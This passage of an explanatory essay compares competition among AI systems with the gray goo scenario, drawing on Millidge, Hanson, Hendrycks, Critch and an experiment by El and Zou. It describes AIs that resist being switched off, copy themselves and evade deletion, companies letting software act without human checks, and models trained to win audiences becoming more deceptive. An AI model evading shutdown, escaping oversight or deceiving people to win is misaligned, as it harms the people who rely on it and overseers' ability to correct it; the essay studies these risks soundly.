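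A probe that can build new probes already has to carry blueprints, maps and a capable AI, so giving it good values, in the form of an instruction to make something worthwhile after the expansion is over, would add almost nothing to the load. If this slowed it by one part in a trillion, the slower side would still get half. But if burning galaxies for speed really made locusts 1 percent faster, a civilization that refused to do it would end up confined to a small corner of one galaxy.

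So a patient civilization might have to burn resources too, at least early on, when each bit of extra speed secures the most territory. The race would eventually end, because galaxies beyond a certain distance are receding too quickly for anyone to reach. As the remaining territory shrinks, extra speed gains less, and there is no reason to burn the last galaxies at all.

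## Would hard competition leave anything worth having?

Even if the most ruthless competitors won everything, they might leave a world less empty than gray goo. The goo is both uniform and worthless, but competition could produce one of these results without the other. It could leave a varied world with nobody to enjoy it, or a happy world of very similar people.

Millidge (2026) disputes both parts of the picture in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a talk he gave in December 2025. He was answering *Meditations on Moloch*, which he admires, and the fear that Malthusian competition would turn all AIs into identical seekers of power and resources.

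### Why plankton are not all alike

Hard competition does not always end with a single winner. Plankton are small drifting organisms, many of which live on sunlight. They multiply until light or nutrients run short, which is Malthusian competition. A great many kinds still exist, even though, as Millidge points out, one part of the ocean is much like another.

Millidge offers several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so strength in one area means weakness in another, and adding to a strength brings diminishing returns. Each species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it. He puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. A very common type attracts enemies that specialize in attacking it, while rare types mostly escape.

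Suppose two types of plankton share a patch of sea. The fast type grows by 25 percent a day and the slow type by 15 percent. With nothing else in the water, the slow type would shrink from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in about 110 days. Now add two viruses, each able to infect only one type. A virus spreads more easily when its hosts are plentiful, so suppose each virus kills 40 percent of its hosts a day when they make up the whole population, 20 percent when they make up half, and so on in proportion.

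| Fast type's share | Fast type's daily change | Slow type's daily change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +21% | −21% |
| 50% | +5% | −5% |
| 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −11% | +11% |

The fast type's share settles at 62.5 percent, because it shrinks above that level and grows below it. The slow type therefore survives even though its growth rate never improves. But the virus can never remove more than 40 percent of the fast type a day, so a type that outgrew its rival by more than 40 percentage points would take over anyway.

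Millidge compares this kind of selection to coalition politics, in which everyone else bands together against whoever is taking over. Other explanations of plankton diversity are less encouraging for AI. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who named the puzzle "the paradox of the plankton" in 1961, suggested that conditions in the water change before any one species has time to outcompete the rest. If he was right, competitors might not stay diverse when they act much faster than their surroundings change.

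AIs could also pass abilities directly to one another. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares this to bacteria swapping genes and notes that it could make the AIs more alike. A program might copy a rival's best ability overnight, which a plankton species cannot do.

Variety alone would not make the outcome of hard competition worth having. Millidge doesn't suppose that plankton have values, so the ocean's diversity is evidence only against the claim that competition makes everything the same.

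### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge disputes the claim that hard competition would leave nothing of value by pointing to human beings, who evolved under the same Malthusian competition as other species. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight among themselves, so selection favored people inclined to cooperate. He argues that affection and friendship secure help in bad times, and that curiosity and play lead animals to discover things they would otherwise miss. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy turns them against anyone who is becoming strong enough to ignore everyone else.

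Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as justice, charity and duty, which they could teach to children. Millidge sees liberalism as a similar invention that lets people who disagree about religion or politics work together. He argues that this helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He reasons that if competition produced creatures who care about such things, a theory in which it always destroys them must be flawed.

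Repeated dealings show how cooperation can pay even for the selfish. Imagine two traders with the same payoffs as the two labs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. They get 50 each if both are honest and 20 each if both cheat, and a lone cheat gets 71. Suppose that each trader starts out honest and afterward does whatever the other did last time, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. A trader who turns to cheating gains 21 once and then loses 30 in every later deal. If p is the chance after each deal that there will be another, honesty pays when

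p ≥ 21 / 51

or about 41 percent. AIs might live far longer than people and forget nothing, which would raise p and give them more reason to be honest. Millidge thinks that they could end up cooperating much better than people do.

Millidge's history shows that competition can produce kindness, but not how often it does. Competition also produced tapeworms and people capable of massacre. As Bostrom pointed out about progress in general, only creatures for whom things went fairly well are around to look back. One commenter on Millidge's talk thought that evolution could have got people to raise families and live in groups in several other ways. A different species of tool-using omnivore might have social instincts as unlike human ones as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's.

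### Conditions that AIs may not meet

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to appear everywhere. They depend on conditions that hold reasonably well among people, but he is unsure whether those conditions would hold among AIs.

Members of a coalition need roughly comparable power, or the strongest can ignore the others, but they don't have to be equals. An AI with 30 percent of all resources would be three times as strong as a rival with 10 percent but weaker than seven such rivals together. Millidge stresses that being "more powerful than anybody" is a long way from being "more powerful than everybody". Coalitions are possible while the strongest AI is between those two points, but not once it becomes a singleton.

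Agents also have to be able to gain from one another. People want many different things, so they can nearly always find something to trade. An AI that cared only about paper clips and another that cared only about staplers would have less to offer each other. Over a long enough future, they might see every piece of metal as worth fighting over.

Much of human morality exists because people can cheat without being seen. AIs may be able to inspect each other's code and internal states, which would make deception very difficult. Cooperation would then be easier than ever, but AIs would have little use for honor or for anger at cheats. Millidge thinks losing these values might be good.

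Trade and promises also require separate agents, but software can copy itself or merge. In Millidge's example, a pharaoh who wants to conquer a neighbor has to send a general, who may decide to take the throne himself. Such problems have kept empires from growing forever. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. One commenter compared the result to a horde of zombies, because an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself and use them to get still more chips, without needing partners.

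Millidge acknowledges that merging could also lead to a singleton. He hopes that a merged mind would have fairly good values, since it would have to appeal to the minds it wanted to absorb, and an AI that didn't care about paper clips would not join one that cared about nothing else. But a commenter pointed out that such an AI might still join. If it wanted staples and had 1 percent of the bargaining power, the merged mind could give staples 1 percent of its attention, and both AIs might be better off. Values would then survive in proportion to their holders' bargaining power, regardless of how good the values were.

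Distance may keep some minds separate. A signal takes minutes to cross a machine built around a star and years to reach the next star, so a mind that wanted to spread would have to send successors able to think for themselves. Millidge expects that some of these would diverge from the original, and that a mind might refuse to send successors it could not trust.

People follow rules because they can't calculate everything. "Thou shalt not steal" saves them from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them, which it usually wouldn't. An AI with enough computing power could work it out every time. Perhaps it would always find that honesty served it better, and a society of such AIs would look civilized. But Millidge concedes that its members would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

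### Cooperation that lasts only while it pays

The most detailed objection in the comments is that useful cooperation isn't friendship. A friend cares about the other person for their own sake. Someone else may behave the same way out of a habit that has served them well, or because they have worked out that it benefits them. The commenter argued that such habits are easy to drop, even without superintelligence. A child who always asks a parent for a ride stops asking after growing up, and a person who has used one kind of calendar for five years can switch after a moment's thought.

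If the chance of another deal falls from 90 percent to 30 percent, the trader who calculates cheats at once, the one who acts from habit cheats a little later, and only a friend stays honest. The commenter saw no value in cooperation based on calculation or habit, and argued that an AI with enough strategic skill would not need curiosity, play or anger either, since it could work out when to explore and when to punish.

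This objection weakens the idea that limited computing power would preserve values, but it doesn't show that competition can produce only calculating agents. Evolution produced people who love their friends, possibly in part because a partner who can't be tempted is more valuable than one who can. If AIs could read each other's minds well enough to tell the difference, they might prefer partners with real commitments and choose calculating AIs less often. But a commitment written into software doesn't have to come with any warmth.

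A second group of commenters accepted that machines might cooperate and asked who would benefit. One wrote that corporations usefully maintain reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another observed that people have been good mainly to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. A third expected people to do badly because they often cooperate even when it hurts them, which selfish, fast-copying rivals could exploit. This commenter thought all the interesting cooperation would happen among the survivors, after people were dead.

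Millidge proposes connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part in the AIs' society. This assumes the AIs would have some use for humans. David Duvenaud, who helped organize the event where Millidge spoke, said after an earlier workshop that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which advanced AI respects human interests, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

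Millidge also distrusts slack. Competitors with spare resources can depart from what works best, and he argues that they mostly drift into strange behavior that nobody values. This describes genes reasonably well, since they change at random. It fits people less well, because they can use slack to act on their preferences, as a cook does by keeping an unpopular soup on the menu. The results of slack therefore depend on the values of those who have it.

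One critic agreed that slack doesn't reliably produce good things but said competition doesn't either, and doubted that anything in nature does. A commenter in the same thread, who appears to be Millidge, mostly accepted this, replying that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but that the result depends on the circumstances. Cooperation among AIs might be common, the commenter added, but it might not include people or resemble anything they would call good. This claim is much weaker than the one the talk seems to make, and better supported.

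### Hanson's crowded future

Robin Hanson has described a Malthusian future in detail and defended it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", or brain emulations, the same thing as the uploads in Bostrom's scenarios. An employer could train one em to do a job and copy it a million times. According to passages quoted on Econlib, competition among the copies would push wages down to nearly the cost of the computer hardware an em runs on. Since a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a dull one, talent would earn hardly any extra pay, and firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

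In Hanson's account, biological people would earn no wages. They would still be immensely prosperous, as the economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2016), but their prosperity would have to come from what they owned. This leaves open what would happen to people who owned nothing.

Hanson notes that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all people until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people still do. Anyone who considers those lives worth living can't dismiss the ems' lives merely because ems are poor. He expects most ems to find it good to be an em.

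Alexander liked the book but doubted that ems would stay human for long. In his review, he predicted that employers would soon remove the ems' interest in sex and give them drugs, until they thought only about their work. He saw little difference between an em in that state and a machine without consciousness.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses. Employees who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. These traits spread because they helped people's ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to adapt them rather than start from scratch. He added that an em economy would want to copy workers like Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays.

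How long this protection lasts depends on whether anyone can get the same benefit more efficiently. Suppose an em who rests for one hour in ten produces 15 percent more in each of the other nine. Over ten hours it produces 10.35 units, against 10 for an em that never rests, so rest survives. If an engineer then finds a way to keep an em fresh without any rest, its output rises to 11.5 units and competition eliminates rest. One reader of Hanson's reply made a similar point about processing power. An em that needed 10 percent less processing power for the same work could, with its copies, take over a whole industry, so research on such changes would be very profitable.

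Even without editing, employers would choose whom to copy. Caplan asked in Econlib (2016) why they would not pick the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such people might truly be content, but their contentment would partly result from how they were selected, so it would be poor evidence that the life would suit anyone else.

Hanson was writing about the early part of the em era and offered no assurances about the long term, whereas Alexander worried about where the process would end. Both could be right, since competition might leave a good deal of human life intact as long as human brains were the best available workers, and then gradually remove it.

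### Would the winners be conscious?

Carlsmith points out that even the locust-like agents he fears most could not be mindless gray goo, since they would have to build spaceships and would keep trying to become more intelligent. A listener at his talk suggested that a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached, because that could be the most efficient method. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but he thought that if other intelligent beings were competing for the same galaxy, the winner would probably have to be smart enough to solve problems as they came up.

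How much this matters depends on whether consciousness comes with intelligence. Perhaps any agent that can model the world and itself, and reflect on its own thinking, is to some degree conscious. In that case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing the abilities agents need to win. If consciousness is instead a separate feature that takes up resources, agents without it would have an advantage, and the outcome would be the society Bostrom describes, in which nobody is conscious. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which is right.

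Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might go along with getting what one wants, but he finds that harder to believe. Some people think beauty follows from good function, as in the gazelle, but he replies that missiles are not very beautiful and factories are only "okay". Competitors might be kind to useful partners, but that would not help the weak. He worries more generally that when two things are merely correlated, strong pressure toward one tends to break the correlation. For example, students who do well on tests usually understand the subject, unless their school teaches only how to pass the tests.

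Consciousness would not make such a world good, either. Conscious creatures can suffer, and locusts would still fight wars, so the result could be worse than an empty universe. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about this world as they now feel about nature, which pleases some and horrifies others. He grants that a constant supply of new strategies might keep it varied and less dreary than endless paper clips. But he thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that he would not want people to let competition run unchecked.

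### Earlier takeovers on Earth

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that something like gray goo has happened on Earth at least twice, with the origin of life and the rise of oxygen.

Around four billion years ago, some arrangement of molecules began to copy itself, and its descendants eventually spread over the planet. As far as anyone knows, nothing was alive before then that could have minded. These descendants would have consumed many of the carbon compounds that had built up before them. They also made it very unlikely that life would start again, since living things would eat any promising mixture of chemicals before it got far. All known organisms appear to descend from a single ancestor, so if other kinds of life ever existed, they seem to have vanished without a trace.

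The second takeover presumably killed large numbers of microbes. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, released as waste by cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water. Most other microbes had evolved without oxygen, and it was poisonous to many of them. Some survived in mud and other places that oxygen did not reach, and microbes that live without it still thrive there and in the human gut. Microbes leave so few fossils that nobody can tell how many kinds disappeared. The oxygen may also have removed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, and ice spread over a large part of the Earth at around that time.

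Oxygen later made much richer forms of life possible. A cell that uses oxygen can get roughly fifteen times as much usable energy from the same amount of sugar as one that doesn't, and large, active animals need oxygen to live. Some of the oxygen also formed the ozone layer, which shields the land from ultraviolet light.

Neither episode matches Drexler's scenario closely. Both took many millions of years, while he imagined days, and the cyanobacteria changed the conditions all organisms had to live in rather than turning their rivals into copies of themselves. Such a change in shared conditions is closer to what people fear from runaway competition in an economy.

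The benefits also came very late. The first animals appeared roughly 1.8 billion years after oxygen began to build up, too late to benefit the microbes it had killed. A billion years is about 40 million human generations. If machines displaced people and something wonderful eventually evolved from the machines, neither the displaced people nor anyone they had cared about would share in it. People are also poor judges of whether the rise of oxygen was good, because they need oxygen to live.

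Nielsen offered these cases to argue that a replicator could be easy to make and hard to stop, not to reassure readers. He thinks people are "not so far from being able to do it again".

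## What would play the part of the replicator in AI?

In the gray goo scenario, one kind of machine copies itself, competes for material and takes over. Nothing in AI combines these roles so neatly. A trained model is easy to copy, but its owner decides how many copies to run. The companies that build models compete hard, but they don't copy themselves. Anyone who applies the analogy to competition in AI therefore has to explain what is multiplying and whether selection acts on it.

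### The case that selection applies

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that AI would meet all three. Developers adapt AI agents to different customers, so the agents differ. New versions reuse old code, data and training methods, and customers adopt some agents far more widely than others.

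Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, stressed that inheritance doesn't require reproduction. A design can spread through imitation, as when Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer had lost its users, eventually adopted the technology underlying Google's Chrome for its own Edge browser.

Hendrycks calls an AI's behavior "selfish" if it helps the AI spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another says only "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI has every option the first has and some more, so it should win more often. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and one that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts it as selfish when an AI helps people build more intelligent successors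 that are harder to understand. This definition is broad enough that selfishness is easy to find, but much of it has little to do with wanting power.

Hendrycks bases the argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)] / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the factor by which each type grows, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive when types with more of the trait grow faster. E(w · Δz) is the average change in the trait from each type to its successor, with fast-growing types counting for more.

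Suppose two AI models share a market equally. Model A breaks rules in 2 percent of its jobs and model B in 10 percent, for an average of 6 percent. Breaking rules wins business, so B's use grows by 20 percent in a year while A's stays level. The new average depends mostly on what the developers do in the meantime:

| What the developers do | New average |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so only selection acts | 6.4% |
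| Both retrain their models and cut rule-breaking by a quarter | 4.8% |
| A's developer copies B to win back customers | 10% |

Selection has a small effect here compared with deliberate changes, which can go in either direction. That effect could add up over many generations, and Hendrycks expects AI generations to become short enough for millions or even billions to fit in a human lifetime. So far, people have started each new generation, and major models have come out months apart.

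### Copies and successors

A trained model is a large file of numbers that a company can load onto thousands of chips. This copying is the part of AI that looks most like gray goo, but selection requires differences between the copies. Living cells make roughly one lasting error for every ten billion units of DNA they copy, and evolution depends on such errors. Computers correct most of their copying errors, so a model's copies start to differ mainly when somebody retrains them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this once a developer has published the file.

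Successive models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ, but people design them and choose which to keep. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare this to dog breeding, which Drexler also used as an example of selection. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies. This selection meets all three of Lewontin's conditions but produces docile animals, so meeting those conditions doesn't imply that AIs will become selfish. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

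AI developers borrow from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution in the wild mostly accumulates small changes within separate family lines. When ideas pass freely between lines, or a designer replaces everything at once, natural selection explains less of the result.

Breeders can still get results they didn't intend. In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution but find it less reassuring. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, their main objection is that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. But a chess program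 has no information about the world outside the board, so it is weak evidence about AIs that can write code and use the internet.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers judge complex systems mainly by how they behave in tests, which can miss rare disasters. If a model failed catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem 99 percent of the time. If a billion people then gave the model one task a day, such failures would happen about a thousand times a day.

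Publishing models also lets many people act as breeders, some of whom will select for attention-grabbing content or skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that dogs had thousands of breeders too, whose varied tastes produced many kinds of dog, and that any harm would come from human aims such as profit, as it does with cigarettes. This answers the claim that blind evolution is already under way, but it answers the competition analogy less well, because the breeders are competing too. A dog lover can keep breeding gentle dogs at a loss, but an AI company that prefers a cautious model needs customers or investors who will pay for it.

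### If an AI copied itself

An AI that spread without its owner's permission would be a much closer match for gray goo. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could be very dangerous if the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. Researchers have seen something like it on a small scale in Tierra, a sealed digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and where parasites appeared, followed by parasites of those parasites.

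Müller and colleagues think such a world could arise outside the laboratory. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. But an AI that can copy itself, with differences that later copies inherit, no longer needs a breeder to evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the three researchers works, an evolving AI could also pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

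Boudry thinks the three overstate how close this is. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programs that rewrite their own code, but people choose the tests that largely determine which programs get successors. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable threshold for telling when a system has become able to evolve.

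Both sides expect a feral AI to be hard to get rid of. Trying to delete the copies would leave the ones best at hiding, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe, since computer viruses and the people who fight them have kept each other in check for decades. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness their ancestors were bred for. A feral AI might be harder to contain than an ordinary virus, because it could study its pursuers and plan around them. But it might also be easier to detect, because a leading AI model can't run on almost any computer, as a virus can. It needs a lot of expensive hardware, and the owners would have reason to notice if somebody else was using it.

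### Companies, states and what they imitate

Companies and states also roughly meet Lewontin's conditions, since they differ, keep many of their habits and grow when they succeed. But there are very few of them. A small advantage in copying speed was enough to win among the vast numbers of molecules in Spiegelman's test tubes, whereas a couple of lucky decisions could outweigh a small advantage among five leading AI companies. States hardly ever disappear, so selection by elimination is even weaker among them.

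Imitation works much faster. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a process that could spread this way. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

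Critch's darker example is a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than people can follow, until they no longer need anyone outside the group. For a while they supply people with plenty of cheap goods. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, water and even oxygen.

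Critch tells the story three ways. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All three versions end the same way because whenever one company slows down, business moves to a faster competitor.

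Some readers asked how this could happen if each company's software faithfully served its shareholders, who need food and air. Critch replied that a board would at first check on the software regularly, then find that these meetings put the company at a disadvantage, and finally tell the software to go ahead without checking in. Every board might wish that all the others would stop. In the story, this can therefore happen even with obedient AI, if the boards fail to agree to end a negative-sum race. But Critch made up all three versions, so their similar endings are not evidence of how strong the pressure would be in reality.

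A practice, such as letting software make decisions without human approval, matches the replicator better than a model or a company does. Practices are what multiply in these stories. They vary, companies copy them, and some spread because the companies that adopt them grow. Unlike a molecule, though, a company's board can understand what it is copying and decide against it.

### What limits the growth

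Freitas calculated that carbon, energy and waste heat would limit gray goo. The growth of AI depends on chips, electricity, money and customers.

Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Freitas's unrestricted goo would double in 69 seconds, so a doubling takes about 340,000 times as long in AI. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough TPUs, another type of AI chip, to match another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

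A few companies control most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Some of the best-known AI developers own hardly any chips and rent them instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

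| Developer | Computing power used, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 and 2.5 million. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. The five developers together probably still used less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

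Electricity supply grows much more slowly than chip production. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 2025 figure was about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025*. The IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the bottlenecks, which include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory chips and the packaging of advanced chips. Each AI task needs less power every year, which offsets some of the shortage.

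Waste heat would slow gray goo on a planetary scale, but it is far from limiting AI. Data centers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and in 2025 they gave off about 55 billion watts on average. By Freitas's figures, gray goo could give off about 180,000 times as much before it warmed the Earth by 4°C.

Money may run short sooner. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and would rise 75 percent in 2026, to around $700 billion. That growth has to slow, because at the same rate spending would exceed the present output of the American economy, about $30 trillion, within seven years.

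How much AI companies can spend depends on what customers will pay now and what investors expect them to pay later, whereas gray goo would need neither customers nor investors. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve customers, about a billion people worldwide, and the other half for research and training. If people stopped paying for AI, the expansion would soon stop. Critch's production web is disturbing partly because its companies sell to one another, so human demand would not limit their growth, although chips and electricity still would.

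### Gray goo and AI side by side

| | Gray goo | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to buyers | None once it is loose | Very high, with about a billion users at one company alone |
| Accident or intent | An escape or a deliberate attack | Companies build and sell it on purpose, though nobody may intend the overall result |
| Ease of detection | Fast goo gives off heat that satellites can measure | Large data centers are easy to find, but a copied model file is not |
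| Number of developers | One careless or hostile group is enough | A handful at the front, and many more who adapt published models |
| Intelligence | Follows a fixed program | Can plan, persuade people and help design its successors |

The biggest practical difference between gray goo and AI is that AI is useful. Hardly anyone would object to destroying gray goo, but shutting down AI would take away something people rely on for work, study or company. AI's usefulness also lets buyers influence what developers make, while no one would have that kind of influence over goo.

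Outsiders can see much of the AI race from public information. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months. But a data center looks much the same from outside whether the model inside is safe or dangerous.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Politicians and researchers more often compare AI to nuclear weapons than to gray goo. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, but they accept that an arms race could develop in military uses of AI. For the wider contest, many prefer terms such as "technology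 race". One study compares it to the American and Soviet space race, which both countries pursued partly for prestige.

The nuclear comparison includes government decisions, secrecy and distrust, which the gray goo analogy leaves out. Governments decided to build the bomb, and frightened or ambitious governments could make similar decisions about AI. Secrecy may not protect a lead, since Soviet spies got into the American bomb project despite its tight security. Rivals can also distrust offers of cooperation. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology because it seemed designed to preserve the American advantage.

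Both technologies also depend on scarce physical inputs, uranium for nuclear technology and advanced chips for AI. The chips are currently very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's AI data centers in China has only 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A rival can also steal a finished model and get the result without the hardware that trained it, which has no close equivalent in nuclear technology.

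The comparison is misleading about who is competing and what for. States controlled nuclear weapons from early on, while private companies lead in AI and sell it to the public. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but no event has produced similar agreement about AI. Hatz argues that such differences can also be useful, because they show which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them for AI.

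A picture of two armed states also leaves out gradual change. Nuclear weapons do most of their harm when they are used, and a country can keep them in silos for decades while its factories, courts and schools carry on much as before. AI affects those institutions through everyday use. If competition leads companies and governments to stop asking people for approval, people can lose their say without an attack or any single decision. Gray goo is a better analogy for that kind of loss because it involves no enemy to negotiate with, but it leaves out the owners, customers and officials who could still choose differently.

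## Has competition worn anything away in AI development so far?

Competition has clearly changed what AI companies promise. It is harder to tell whether it has made their models less safe, because much of the evidence comes from a simulation, the companies' own documents, and tests that the models may distinguish from real use.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small published language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about news articles. The two Stanford researchers took the name Moloch from Alexander's essay.

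The audience was also software, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing 20 people with different life stories. Each one read two messages about the same product, candidate or article, wrote down a reaction and chose a favorite. In one training method, El and Zou discarded the less popular message and trained the model that produced both to write more like the winner. This is selection, much as in Spiegelman's test tubes, but for a single round. In the other method, the model also learned to predict the audience's reactions.

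The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, each competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with their sources and flagged the misleading ones. People who rechecked 100 of its verdicts mostly agreed with them. In one example, the untrained model did not mention a watch case's material. After the simpler training, it praised the case's "high-quality materials", and after the other kind, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a material not in the product description.

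El and Zou found that a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Each gain is the trained model's margin above a 50 percent win rate, so 6.3 percent means that it won about 56 contests in every 100.

The social media figures come from a single training run, but the two sales figures come from different training methods and the two election figures from different models. The table groups figures by run and uses the training method in which the model also learned to predict reactions.

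| Task and problem | Model | Contests won | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, false claims | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, false claims | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
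| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales result is weak. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, and GPT-4o, which checked the pitches three times, twice flagged exactly the same share before and after training. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, and the three checks gave similar results. But Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. The two models ended up closer together, so the training may have moved them toward what this audience liked, which did not always mean more false posts.

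Dishonesty also explains little of the success in sales. Misleading pitches made up 2.6 percent of Llama's total, and about half of them would have won anyway. Even if all of them had won, they would account for at most 1.3 points of its 5.9-point lead. A company could throw out the flagged pitches and keep most of the gain, so the loss of honesty is reversible here. Populist language, which is legal, would be harder to remove. It appeared in a quarter of Llama's campaign statements after training, up from 23 percent.

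El and Zou also tested whether real people would respond as the simulated ones did. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. Simulated audiences can therefore predict what writing appeals to people at first sight, but not how buyers react once they have the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish made-up claims.

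The results also depend on how the researchers describe the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with listeners defined by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. On average, false sales claims and populism again rose by nearly a fifth, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

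### Do markets give people what they want?

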